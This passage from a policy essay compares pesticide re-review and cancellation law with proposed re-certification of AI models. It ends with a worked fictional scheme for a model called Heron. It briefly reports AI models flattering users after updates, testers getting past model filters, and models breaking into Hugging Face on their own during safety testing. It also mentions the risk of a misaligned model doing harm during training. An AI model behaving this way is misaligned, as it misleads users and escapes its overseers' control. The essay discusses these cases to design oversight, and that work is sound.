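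The government may pay part of the cost. If EPA suspends a pesticide as an imminent hazard and later cancels it, the U.S. Code generally entitles people who owned stocks of it to compensation for their losses. The government also reimburses some of a company's storage costs after a recall. This is fair to a farmer who bought a legal product in good faith, but it makes suspension more expensive for the government.

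### Why companies usually agree to cancel

A company can ask EPA to cancel a registration, or just some of its uses, at any time. EPA publishes the request and allows 30 days for comments. If the pesticide has a minor agricultural use and its loss would hurt growers, EPA normally has to wait 180 days, which gives another company time to take over the registration.

Many of these requests have little to do with safety and concern products that sell poorly. When EPA does have safety concerns, negotiating can benefit both sides. The company avoids legal costs and a public finding that its product is unsafe, and it may keep some uses or get time to sell its remaining stock. EPA gets restrictions in place sooner and can assign its lawyers to other cases.

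Hornstein favoured private negotiation, although it leaves out farmworkers and neighbours, because he thought companies would offer less in public. But he wanted EPA to announce when talks began, publish the proposed result for comment and check later whether it reduced harm. He had reason to want that check, because in 1986 EPA's own tracking system showed that companies were not meeting almost half the requirements in 74 interim registration decisions.

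EPA settled the terms for withdrawing flubendiamide, an insecticide that kills caterpillars, in advance. The Center for Biological Diversity reports that EPA knew by 2008 that flubendiamide was very toxic to small water animals and built up in the environment. The agency approved it on the condition that its maker, Bayer, would do more studies and request cancellation immediately if they showed unacceptable harm. EPA concluded that they did and asked Bayer in January 2016 to request cancellation, but Bayer refused.

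EPA then moved to cancel the registration for breach of the condition. Hearings in such cases are as narrow and quick as those over missing data, so the judge excluded the scientific dispute and ruled for EPA. According to Agri-Pulse's *EPA judge upholds pesticide registration cancellation*, she said the agency "took a leap of faith" when it approved flubendiamide. The appeals board upheld the cancellation in July but let shops sell their remaining stocks and farmers use them, as Bayer's *Appeals Board Allows Growers to Use Existing Stocks of Belt* (2016) reports.

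Flubendiamide stayed on sale for about eight years after EPA knew of the hazard. Once EPA asked Bayer to withdraw it, the dispute took only six months, even though Bayer broke its promise to comply. Bayer objected that it never got to argue the science at the hearing, and the objection has some force because EPA itself had decided what the studies showed.

### When outsiders go to court

In 2007 two environmental groups, Pesticide Action Network North America and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned EPA to revoke every food residue limit for the insecticide chlorpyrifos, according to The Peanut Grower. Chlorpyrifos can damage the nervous system, and studies have linked it to harm to children's developing brains. Food can't legally be sold across state lines if it contains residues of a pesticide for which EPA has no limit in place, so revoking the limits would stop the use of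 chlorpyrifos on food without a cancellation hearing.

EPA proposed to revoke the limits in 2015, then rejected the petition in 2017 after a change of president. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit gave the agency 60 days to issue a final rule without taking public comments or gathering more facts. EPA revoked all the limits that August. Six months later, EPA (2022) rejected every objection to the rule, and the limits expired on 28 February.

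A manufacturer and several growers' groups sued in a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit. In November 2023 that court threw out the rule, finding that EPA had not properly considered keeping the limits for 11 crops that its scientists had provisionally judged safe in 2020. According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos*, all the limits came back into force on 28 December 2023. The ban, which EPA had taken 14 years to adopt after the petition, had lasted 22 months.

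EPA next proposed to revoke the limits for all but the 11 crops, as Growing Produce's *New Update in the Fight Over Chlorpyrifos Insecticide* reports. The exceptions include apples, soybeans and wheat, according to DTN's *EPA Further Restricts Chlorpyrifos Use* (2024). EPA does not seem to have finalized that rule. Meanwhile, companies have voluntarily given up some products. JD Supra's *EPA Announces Final Cancellation Order* reports that EPA cancelled four products in June 2024 and changed the terms for using up stocks of five others.

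The Ninth Circuit had good reason to lose patience, but its deadline left EPA little time to work out which uses it could defend. A similar case may be developing over glyphosate in oats. Environmental Working Group's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026) asks a court to make EPA answer a 2018 petition, which the agency says it expects to address during its wider review of glyphosate.

A ban imposed by a court may not last either. In 2016 EPA approved spraying the weedkiller dicamba over soybeans and cotton genetically modified to survive it. The next summer, farmers across the Midwest and South reported that dicamba had drifted onto other crops and damaged them. A federal appeals court struck down the approval about three years later, in June 2020. EPA approved dicamba again less than five months after that, with new restrictions. Another court struck down the second approval in February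 2024, but EPA let farmers use existing stocks that season. The agency proposed a third approval in July 2025 and granted it in early 2026.

The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026) attributes the latest approval partly to industry influence inside EPA. The Center says a soybean lobbyist who sought a meeting about dicamba in March 2025 joined EPA a few months later and reviewed drafts of its assessments. The Center has sued for more records. The agency can approve the same product again even without such influence, because a ruling of this kind usually finds fault with how the agency reached its decision, and the agency can correct that fault.

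### Switching off a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes by refusing new requests. Customers hold no copies, so there are no existing stocks to use up or collect. Restoring an older version can take longer. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to bring back the previous GPT-4o after the sycophantic update of April 2025.

Users can make it hard to withdraw a model even when doing so is technically easy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others treated it as a friend or companion. They protested so strongly that Sam Altman promised the next day to bring it back for paying customers.

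OpenAI tried again in January 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which probably meant hundreds of thousands of people. More protests followed, but OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

OpenAI was replacing an old product in both cases, so it was free to give way the first time. A regulator withdrawing a dangerous model might face the same protests. GPT-4o had a history of flattering people, and the regulator would also have to consider that some of those most upset to lose such a model may be the people it harms most. Their distress is a reason to help them through the change, but not to keep the model in service indefinitely.

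### Open weights after a recall

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2. The team took them down within about a day, explaining that it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and were posting copies, so the team couldn't recall the model.

A pesticide is easier to recall than an AI model because people can return the physical bottles, whereas someone who "returns" a model can keep an identical copy. Pesticide stocks also shrink as farmers use them, while running a model doesn't use it up.

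A recall could still reduce the use of an open-weight model. Regulators could order the developer, the main sharing websites and cloud companies to stop offering it. They could also adapt the duty to report pesticide stocks by requiring any business that runs a withdrawn model for more than, say, 100,000 people to declare this and switch it off. Most ordinary users would then lose access, but a determined criminal with a private copy would not. A recall therefore makes more sense for a model that gives bad medical advice to many people than for one that could help a few people build a weapon. The main safeguard against the second kind is the decision whether to release the weights.

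### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. Such a power would have been useful to EPA in April 2024, when AMVAC said it had stopped selling DCPA but remained free to start again.

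Under EU market rules that the Act applies to these developers, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company promptly afterwards. This procedure is similar to an emergency suspension under US pesticide law.

The Act is less clear about what recalling a model would involve. It defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A developer can do that for a model on its own servers. If the weights have been published, the developer could delete its own copy and ask others to delete theirs, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was enough.

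### What an AI regulator could borrow

Provisional suspension with a fast hearing would transfer well to hosted models. If an official test showed that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack for an untrained user, the regulator could order the developer to switch off that ability the same day. The law could keep the deadlines for pesticide suspensions and add a 14-day limit for presenting evidence. If each step took its full time, the developer would have a decision 41 days after receiving the order. During that time, it could argue that the test was flawed or that its filters would stop the attack.

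The regulator should be able to suspend one feature, or one group of users' access, without starting a full withdrawal, as Hornstein wanted for pesticides. A wrongful suspension could still cost a developer a lot of business, so the order should expire unless the regulator defends it by a set date. Requiring the government to compensate every customer for lost business would probably make officials too reluctant to act, so refunds from the developer would be a better starting point.

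Phase-out periods also suit AI models, but their length should depend on why the model is withdrawn. EPA's policy on existing stocks sensibly lets people use up a product that is merely outdated, but usually not one withdrawn because it is dangerous. A hospital that has tested its procedures on an old model may need six months to test a replacement. Anthropic already promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A regulator could treat that as a minimum for ordinary retirements and allow no notice period when a model is withdrawn because it has an ability that threatens lives.

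Hornstein also suggested reducing the use of pesticides in stages when safer alternatives exist. The price would rise as supply fell, so farmers who could switch easily would do so first, while others would still have access for a time. An AI regulator could similarly close a model to new customers immediately, then lower the limit on total use every month. This would suit a model that was noticeably less safe than its successor but not dangerous enough to suspend. Customers who needed more time could apply for it, but would have to show what they were doing to switch.

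Withdrawal agreed in advance may be the most useful of these tools for AI, since many approvals would have to be conditional. But the flubendiamide condition depended on Bayer asking for cancellation, and Bayer refused. So an AI approval should end automatically when a stated event occurs, such as two independent teams bypassing the model's safeguards in more than 1% of attempts. The developer could then challenge the result, including the science, but the model would stay out of service in the meantime.

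The conditions would also have to specify in advance how customers would move to another model and who would pay. The developer could set aside money for this before launch, much as EPA can require a pesticide company to prove that it can afford a recall. Because a developer can't recall open weights, a regulator could require it to offer the model as a hosted service for several months before releasing them. That would give at least some problems time to appear while the developer could still switch the model off.

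## What re-review has achieved, and who carries it out

Cancellation is the most visible result of re-reviewing pesticides, so regulators often report how many pesticides they have removed. Those totals include both pesticides that a regulator found dangerous and pesticides that companies stopped supporting because they sold poorly.

### The first two big reviews

US reregistration covered about 1,150 active ingredients, which EPA grouped into 613 cases. According to EPA's *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review*, the agency completed decisions in 384 of them (63%). The other 229 (37%) ended early because no registered products were left by the time EPA was ready to decide. In the 384 completed decisions, EPA ended some uses and registrations and restricted others.

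EPA then had to apply the decisions to individual products. By the end of fiscal 2016, 11,702 of 24,975 products had lost their registrations, more than the 8,612 that EPA had reregistered or amended. EPA says cancellations at this stage ordinarily happen because the company didn't pay its annual fee or asked to cancel. Later progress consisted almost entirely of cancellations. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Issues Annual Progress Report on Pesticide Reregistration Performance Measures and Goals* reports that in fiscal 2022, 83 of the 86 products EPA dealt with were cancelled, and 3,826 were still waiting.

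The EU's first review took 16 years and ended in March 2009. It covered about 1,000 active substances on sale before 1993. According to a Commission text on the news site EUbusiness, about 250 (26%) passed. Another 67% dropped out because companies submitted no file, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew it. About 70 substances failed because the assessment did not show that people could use them safely.

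Androulla Vassiliou, then the EU's health commissioner, credited the review with removing more than two-thirds of the substances and said "our food has become greener", according to Fruitnet's *Pesticide testing*. The figures don't support such a strong claim, because most of the substances that disappeared never got a full safety verdict. Some would surely have failed, and a company that expects its substance to fail has good reason to withdraw it. The share removed because of safety problems could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 74%. Manufacturers worried that growers with unusual crops or pests might lose the only product that worked for them, according to Pest Magazine's *Pesticide review programme completed under Directive 91/414/EEC*.

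### What the current US round has changed

EPA breaks down the results of registration review, as of September 2025, by the three divisions that run it:

| Type of pesticide | Cases decided | Needing risk mitigation | Mitigation fully in place | Needing no mitigation | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 394 | 357 | 77 | 37 | 89 |
| Antimicrobial | 94 | 35 | 12 | 59 | 29 |
| Biopesticide | 151 | 0 | 0 | 151 | 35 |
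| Total | 639 | 392 | 89 | 247 | 153 |

Risk mitigation means new restrictions. The cases that did and didn't need them already add up to 639, so it is unclear where the 153 cancelled cases belong or how far they overlap with the rest.

EPA found something to change in 91% of the conventional cases. This is better evidence for periodic review than any count of cancellations, because these pesticides were still on sale and most had been through reregistration or a modern first approval. It is weaker evidence of how much safer they became, because EPA counts protective equipment and advisory wording on the label as mitigation, as well as ending a use. Only 89 of the 392 cases, or 23%, had all their restrictions in place. In the other 303, EPA had decided that people or wildlife needed more protection, but some or all of it was still missing.

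Cancelled cases are harder to interpret because EPA can give the same reason for closing cases on very different substances. In August 2025 it closed the cases for jojoba oil, calcium lactate and DCPA, stating that the last US registrations for all three had ended, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *EPA Closes Pesticide Cases Involving Jojoba Oil and Calcium Lactate* (2025). Jojoba oil is a common ingredient in skin cream, while DCPA is a weedkiller that EPA had stopped with an emergency order to protect unborn babies.

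### What drove EPA's cancellations

Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, studied how EPA chose which pesticide uses to cancel. They examined 19 pesticides that were used on food, had caused cancer in laboratory animals and had gone through special review between 1975 and 1989. EPA made a separate decision for each crop, 245 in total, and cancelled 39% of the uses. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how cancer risk, growers' losses (both as estimated by EPA) and comments from different groups affected the chance of cancellation.

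EPA seems to have weighed risks against benefits, as the law requires. Cancellation was more likely when a pesticide posed a higher cancer risk to the workers who applied it, and about one percentage point less likely for each extra $1 million in expected losses to growers. For example, EPA proposed to cancel all 65 food uses of the fungicide captan but eventually cancelled only the 44 for which it expected the losses to be negligible.

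EPA's decisions implied that it would accept costs of about $35 million to prevent one case of cancer among applicators, but only $60,000 to prevent one among people eating the food. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials cared more about a small, identifiable group facing high risks, and that they discounted the estimates for food, which were known to tend to overstate the risk. The $35 million figure is rough because its standard error is more than half its size and the calculation assumes that 10,000 applicators were exposed.

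Comments from environmental groups raised the chance of cancellation by about twice as much as comments from growers lowered it, though growers and academics together outweighed the environmental groups. This doesn't prove that the comments changed EPA's decisions, because environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life, and their comments may partly reflect risks that the model measured badly. A serious gap in this study of interest groups is that it couldn't estimate the influence of manufacturers, because they commented on nearly every decision.

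EPA also assumed in its risk estimates that nothing would replace a cancelled pesticide, although farmers usually switched to another one. So the study explains EPA's decisions fairly well, but it can't be used to estimate how many cancers those decisions prevented.

### Comparing US bans with other countries'

In *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides*, Donley (2019) checked the status of more than 500 farm pesticides in the US, the EU, Brazil and China. Donley counted a US or EU pesticide as banned only if the regulator had made that decision itself, and as "not approved" if the company had withdrawn it or let the approval expire.

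Of the pesticides that American farmers could use outdoors, 72 were banned or being phased out in the EU, 17 in Brazil and 11 in China. Those 72 made up 322 million of the 1.2 billion pounds of pesticides that US farmers used in 2016. Only two pesticides were banned in the US and allowed in the EU.

Donley also found that 134 agricultural ingredients had lost their US approval since 1970. EPA forced out 37 of them, only five since 2000. The other 97 were withdrawn voluntarily or expired. Donley's main complaint is that EPA now needs the industry's consent to remove an ingredient, and that companies mostly consent when a product has stopped making money. Companies gave up ten organophosphates (nerve-poisoning insecticides) after 2002, and use of all ten had already fallen steeply.

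Donley works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which regularly sues EPA. The paper's method also has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The line between forced and voluntary cancellations is blurred. The maker of mevinphos gave up the pesticide after EPA made clear that it was about to suspend it. DCPA would probably count as voluntary too, because its manufacturer requested the final cancellation, but EPA had already stopped all sales. Conversely, some cancellations counted as "bans" followed unpaid fees or missing studies.

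A more basic objection is that bans are a poor measure of safety, because a country can restrict a pesticide tightly without banning it, and a ban can push farmers towards something worse. Donley replies that restrictions often fail in practice. Paraquat remained legal in the US under strict rules and still killed at least one person a year from 2012. Donley also admits that nobody knows how often bans have led to bad substitutes.

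Voluntary cancellations jumped after Congress raised fees and data requirements in 1988, and again after it raised fees in 2004. This suggests that re-review works partly by making it more expensive to keep a product on the market, which leads companies to drop products that earn little, whether or not they are dangerous. This is useful for removing old, toxic pesticides that nobody wants to pay to test, but it also wastefully removes low-risk products such as jojoba oil.

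Re-review clearly caused the new restrictions on conventional pesticides and the 70 failures in Europe. It probably caused a good part of the withdrawals, but expiring patents, resistant pests and company mergers would have removed some of those products anyway. It is harder still to tell whether fewer people fell ill, because that requires good records of poisonings. In fiscal 2025, EPA set aside $470,000 for a programme that investigates pesticide illness at work but paid out none of it, because of uncertainty at the health agency that runs the programme.

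### Money and staff

Pesticide companies pay EPA a fee for each application and an annual fee for each product on sale. The annual fees mainly fund the re-review of older chemicals. Fees have usually covered about a third of the pesticide programme's budget, and Congress provides the rest.

Congress wanted to stop fees from replacing public money, so the law forbids EPA to charge application fees if the programme's appropriation falls below $166 million. In fiscal 2025 the appropriation was about $138 million, but Congress let EPA keep charging. Enforcing the rule would have taken away EPA's fee income because of a shortfall that Congress had created. A future AI regulator would need a better safeguard, one that does not remove its fee income when its public funding falls.

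That year, EPA finished 65% of its fee-based applications late. It denied none outright, but companies withdrew 106, and EPA closed another 18 with a notice that it could not grant them yet, mostly because studies were missing or inadequate. So weak applications tend to stay in the system and take up staff time instead of being refused.

The pesticide office had the equivalent of 809 full-time staff in 2005, 495 in 2018 and 553 in 2025. Only about 103 of the 553 worked on registration review. EPA has also assigned 54 research scientists to a separate group that helps with the assessments. But many senior jobs were unfilled in March 2026, according to slides by the office's director, Messina (2026), in *AAPCO Meeting*. Three of the seven divisions had an acting director and no deputy, and the charter of the office's public advisory committee had expired.

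More staff would help, but they wouldn't solve everything. EPA was already years behind on reregistration when it had 809 people.

### New products in the queue

Time that toxicologists spend re-examining old pesticides is time they can't spend assessing new ones, and manufacturers argue that the delay keeps better products from farmers. CropLife America, the manufacturers' trade association, told Agri-Pulse in 2026 that EPA's scientists had finished work on more than 80 applications that were still waiting for a decision, well past their legal deadlines. A farmers' group added that a two-month delay in approval can keep a product from farmers for a year, because it misses the growing season.

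Newer pesticides aren't always safer, though. CropLife's priorities included the new weedkiller epyrifenacil and new uses for an existing one, isoxaflutole. The Center for Food Safety, which often sues EPA, says that epyrifenacil caused liver tumours in rodents and that EPA considers isoxaflutole likely to cause cancer in people.

The industry's argument is stronger for biopesticides, which are based on microbes and other natural materials. EPA re-reviewed 151 biopesticide cases and decided that none needed new restrictions. Yet in fiscal 2025 it finished 62% of biopesticide applications late. In the largest category for new biopesticide ingredients, decisions took an average of 838 days instead of the allowed 573. Where one of these products could replace a more toxic chemical, the delay probably does some harm.

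AI would have the same problem if one small group of testers handled both re-certification and new releases. A developer might have to keep an older, less safe model in service while its replacement waited for approval.

### Why manufacturers produce the studies

Manufacturers pay for most pesticide safety studies because they profit from the product and few governments would spend millions testing a chemical for a private company. The data that Cropper and colleagues used had gaps both where the government paid and where manufacturers did. EPA had to pay for estimates of a pesticide's benefits, and about a third of the uses had no dollar figure, largely because the agency couldn't afford to collect the data. Manufacturers had to supply the risk data, but many risk estimates were missing too, usually because the toxicology studies weren't reliable enough.

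Good Laboratory Practice rules deal with part of this problem. A laboratory must follow a written plan, name one person responsible for the study, have separate staff check the work, and keep the raw data and specimens for government inspectors. These rules make it much harder to invent results, as Industrial Biotest did in the 1970s. But a laboratory can follow every rule and still run a study that is too small or looks for the wrong effect.

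Outside scientists can catch some of those faults. EPA takes difficult questions to its Scientific Advisory Panel. In Europe, more than 100 scientists take part in the peer review of each draft assessment, according to EFSA's *How Europe ensures pesticides are safe*. They mostly examine the company's studies without repeating them. The company must also submit relevant papers from scientific journals, which are supposed to provide a more independent view.

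### The retracted glyphosate paper

One such paper turned out to be less independent than it appeared. In 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. The review concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people and became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate.

In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee proposed that Monsanto's staff write a new paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak", adding that this was how the company had handled the 2000 review. The journal did not retract the review until late 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes complained. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes the editor,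 Martin van den Berg, who said nobody had raised the issue with him before. His retraction notice cited Monsanto's apparent part in the writing and the review's reliance on the company's unpublished studies for its conclusions on cancer.

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the paper's acknowledgements made the company's role clear. EPA says it never relied on the paper for any of its conclusions about glyphosate, though an EPA assessment cited it, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). EPA could have cited the paper without relying on it, since agencies cite many papers that don't affect their conclusions.

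In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) want the retraction reversed. The 66 authors, some of whom work for chemical companies or consultancies, argue that the editor identified no scientific error. They say the retracted review left out some studies because they belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews with access to those studies reached the same conclusion. Helmut Greim, one of the 66, led one of the later reviews they cite.

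The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and regulators who read the original animal studies had less need of a summary. But for 25 years readers treated the paper as an outside opinion and gave it more weight than they would have given a Monsanto report. Only a lawsuit revealed who had helped write it, and no one corrected the record for another eight years.

### Who could review AI models

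Several governments can already test advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute has run some of the most demanding public tests of models' hacking ability, though the government set it up without legal power to demand access. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three.

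None of them has anything like EPA's experience of reviewing hundreds of products on a schedule, and the workload could be large. If each review took one specialist a full year, a regulator that reviewed 30 models twice a year would need 60 specialists and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Outside evaluators are starting to fill some of this gap. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

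OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for studying AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

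These evaluators work inside Anthropic and can ask an engineer why a test was dropped, which gives them an advantage over EPA's scientists, who mostly read what a company sends them. But they have no authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. However, a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and they can order it to make changes, while METR can only publish its findings.

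The right to redact also needs an outside check. A pesticide company that wants to keep its formula secret may have to persuade a court, and the maker of Captan 80 WG failed to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves what is too confidential to publish. That may be reasonable for details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but a company could use the same right to hide an embarrassing result. A law could require companies to send the complete report to the regulator and let the regulator settle disputes. The public version would state roughly how much was missing and why. Delays should have a fixed limit, perhaps 30 days, because a report that arrives six months late may describe a model that few people still use.

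The glyphosate paper suggests another rule. Each evaluation should state who wrote it, who at the developer saw a draft, and what changed afterwards. Evaluators will often need a developer's help to understand its model, which is fine if readers know about it.

Developers should still pay for most of the testing, but they shouldn't choose the tester. They could pay an annual fee for each model in service, as pesticide companies do for each product, and the regulator could use the money to pay evaluators it chooses. An evaluator that found serious problems then wouldn't have to worry about losing the client.

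### How to tell whether AI re-certification works

An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake of crediting its reviews with every withdrawal. Most commercial models are retired within a few years anyway, so a regulator could report dozens of withdrawals without having caused any. To prevent this, developers should file each model's expected retirement date and recent usage before its review begins. If a model is then retired early, or loses a feature the developer had planned to keep, the review probably contributed.

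The regulator should also count a restriction only when it is working. Of EPA's 392 cases needing mitigation, 89 have all of it in place, and EPA's record would look much worse if it reported only those 89. For a hosted model, testers could check within days whether a new filter was running and whether it stopped the attacks that prompted it.

The most useful measure would be the change in risk. Testers could attack each model before the review and again three months after it, using some methods the developer had never seen. If the share of successful attempts to get help with a cyberattack fell from 12% to 3%, that would be good evidence of improvement, provided the testers tried equally hard both times. The regulator would also need to count how often the model refused legitimate requests, because a developer can make almost any model look safe by having it refuse more.

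Test results still don't directly measure harm to people. For common problems, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, the regulator could compare complaints per million users before and after a review. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack would be almost no evidence of whether the reviews had prevented one, so the regulator would have to rely on test results for those risks.

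Even a clear improvement might have happened without the review, since developers keep working on their models. The best way to measure the review's effect would be to review similar systems in random order and compare those already reviewed with those still waiting. J. J. Keller's *Subpart C registration review procedures* explains that EPA's schedule generally follows the age of each registration. Older chemicals differ from newer ones in many ways, so that schedule can't provide this comparison. There are too few frontier models for a random order to reveal much, and nobody should leave the most dangerous ones until last for the sake of an experiment. But there may be hundreds of customer-service bots and medical assistants built on those models, enough to learn something from the comparison.

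The regulator should also find out where users went after it restricted a model. If they moved to an open-weight model with no filters, the restriction may have made things worse. Cloud companies could report changes in the use of rival models without revealing anything about individual customers.

An AI regulator should publish all of these figures every quarter, while the models they cover are still in use. EPA published its results for fiscal 2025 on 9 July 2026, more than nine months after the year ended, according to its *Implementing the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act of 2022 (PRIA 5)* (2026). That delay hardly matters for a chemical that will be on sale for decades.

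## A re-certification scheme worked through for one AI model

A legislature could combine the parts of pesticide law that seem worth copying into one scheme. This section applies that scheme to a fictional AI model, Heron, to help show where the scheme would fail. Heron's developer, Tarn, a customer called Fennick, and all the dates, test results and costs are also fictional.

### The rules

The regulator issues certificates at two levels. A base model's certificate covers one exact set of weights and at least one complete system built on them. The regulator tests the model with and without its safeguards. An outside company needs a separate product certificate if it offers a modified model to more than a million people or uses one for sensitive work such as health care or lending. Other users only have to name the base model, and they rely on its developer's tests.

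| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| How long does a certificate last? | 12 months, with no renewal for a model that will retire within 60 days of the expiry date |
| What brings a review forward? | A repeatable test showing an ability on a short published list, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, or a death that the model probably caused |
| What must the developer supply? | Complete evidence 60 days before expiry; notice of every change to weights or instructions; any result showing a new dangerous ability, within ten days |
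| What if the regulator is late? | The certificate continues if the developer filed on time, but its protection from lawsuits stops on the due date; if the developer caused the delay, the certificate lapses |
| What stops use in the meantime? | The regulator can suspend one feature or product the same day and must decide within 41 days; the developer has the burden of persuasion |

An early review of the base model replaces the annual one, and the next annual review is due 12 months later. Developers pay annual fees to the regulator, which chooses the evaluators.

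Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would list its requirements while the model was still in training, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. Only the testing and the decision would be left for the weeks before release.

### What a full evaluation takes

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most large-scale risks, but outside testers often get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists the access that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked the results. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5.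 *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that the longest access at xAI was more than five weeks. Many developers disclose nothing, so these cases may not be typical.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say the time they get to test a model is shrinking from weeks to days. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames the voluntary nature of access, because testers who depend on a company for it "have to stay on their good side". A legal right to 20 business days and enough computing capacity would fix much of this.

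Nobody seems to have published the price of a full evaluation, but Axios reports the price of one component. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a test in which models attack software through serious flaws that nobody has made public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, and testers would have to replace each one once the software maker fixed it. A regulator might save money by borrowing flaws that software makers have found in their own products but not yet fixed.

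Heron's full review would cost $1.5 million, though this figure is a guess. Ten people would spend four weeks on testing and four on the decision. At $9,000 per person per week, their time would cost $720,000, and computing would add $780,000. The total is small compared with the cost of training the most capable models, which *Certified Safe* put at more than $100 million in 2024.

Testing itself can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. The regulator would need well-isolated computers, and even those might not contain a much more capable model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Re-certifying models already in public use would not address that risk.

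### Heron's 18 months

| Month and event | Rule | Who acts | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: release | Full review | Evaluators test; the regulator decides | 8 weeks | $1.5 million |
| 2: new instructions | Notice after agreed tests | Tarn | 1 day | $5,000 |
| 5: update to the weights | Notice, then the regulator's own tests | Tarn and the regulator | 3 days | $40,000 |
| 7: outside fine-tune | Product certificate | Fennick applies; Tarn and the regulator test | 4 weeks | $100,000 |
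| 9: new testing method | Suspension of one feature; early full review | The regulator acts; Tarn must persuade it | 38 days for the suspension hearing; 17 weeks for the review | $1.5 million |
| 14: a death | Incident report; product suspension | Fennick reports; the regulator investigates | 2 weeks | $100,000 |
| 16: successor | Retirement notice; new product certificate | Tarn and Fennick | 60 days | $100,000, plus the successor's own review |

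In month 2, Tarn adds an instruction for Heron to match each user's tone. In automatic tests with hostile users, 1.1% of Heron's replies now endorse violence or hatred, above the 0.5% that the certificate allows. Tarn could apply for approval of the change, but instead it rewrites the instruction, repeats the tests and notifies the regulator that evening.

The update in month 5 makes more use of customers' ratings. It passes the agreed tests, so Tarn puts it into service at once. The regulator then compares the update with the version it reviewed at release, using tests that Tarn has never seen, and finds that the new Heron praises bad business plans far more often. Tarn restores the earlier version on the third day, after millions of people have used the flattering one. Making Tarn wait for the regulator's tests would have prevented this, but it would have delayed dozens of harmless updates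 a year by three days each.

Fennick sells an assistant that answers patients' medical questions. In month 7 it fine-tunes Heron on 40,000 conversations between patients and nurses. Tarn runs the training on its own servers and tests the result with questions similar to those in the conversations. The fine-tuned model recommends doses too readily, so the regulator certifies it on condition that a filter sends questions about doses to a pharmacist.

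Two months later, university researchers publish a way to make many copies of a model work together for days. With this method, Heron breaks into a simulated company network in four of ten attempts, whereas at release it had failed every time. Officials repeat the test within five days and suspend the feature that lets Heron run code unsupervised. Tarn argues at its hearing that its filters would stop an attacker, but the regulator's testers get past them in 6% of attempts, and Tarn loses on day 38. Customers can still use Heron for everything else.

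The discovery also brings the full review forward. Tarn files complete evidence in month 10, so a decision is due in month 12, when the first certificate expires. Two other developers release models that month, and the regulator finishes five weeks late. Heron stays in service because Tarn didn't cause the delay, but Tarn has no protection from lawsuits during those weeks. The new certificate allows verified businesses to run code unsupervised and keeps the feature off for everyone else.

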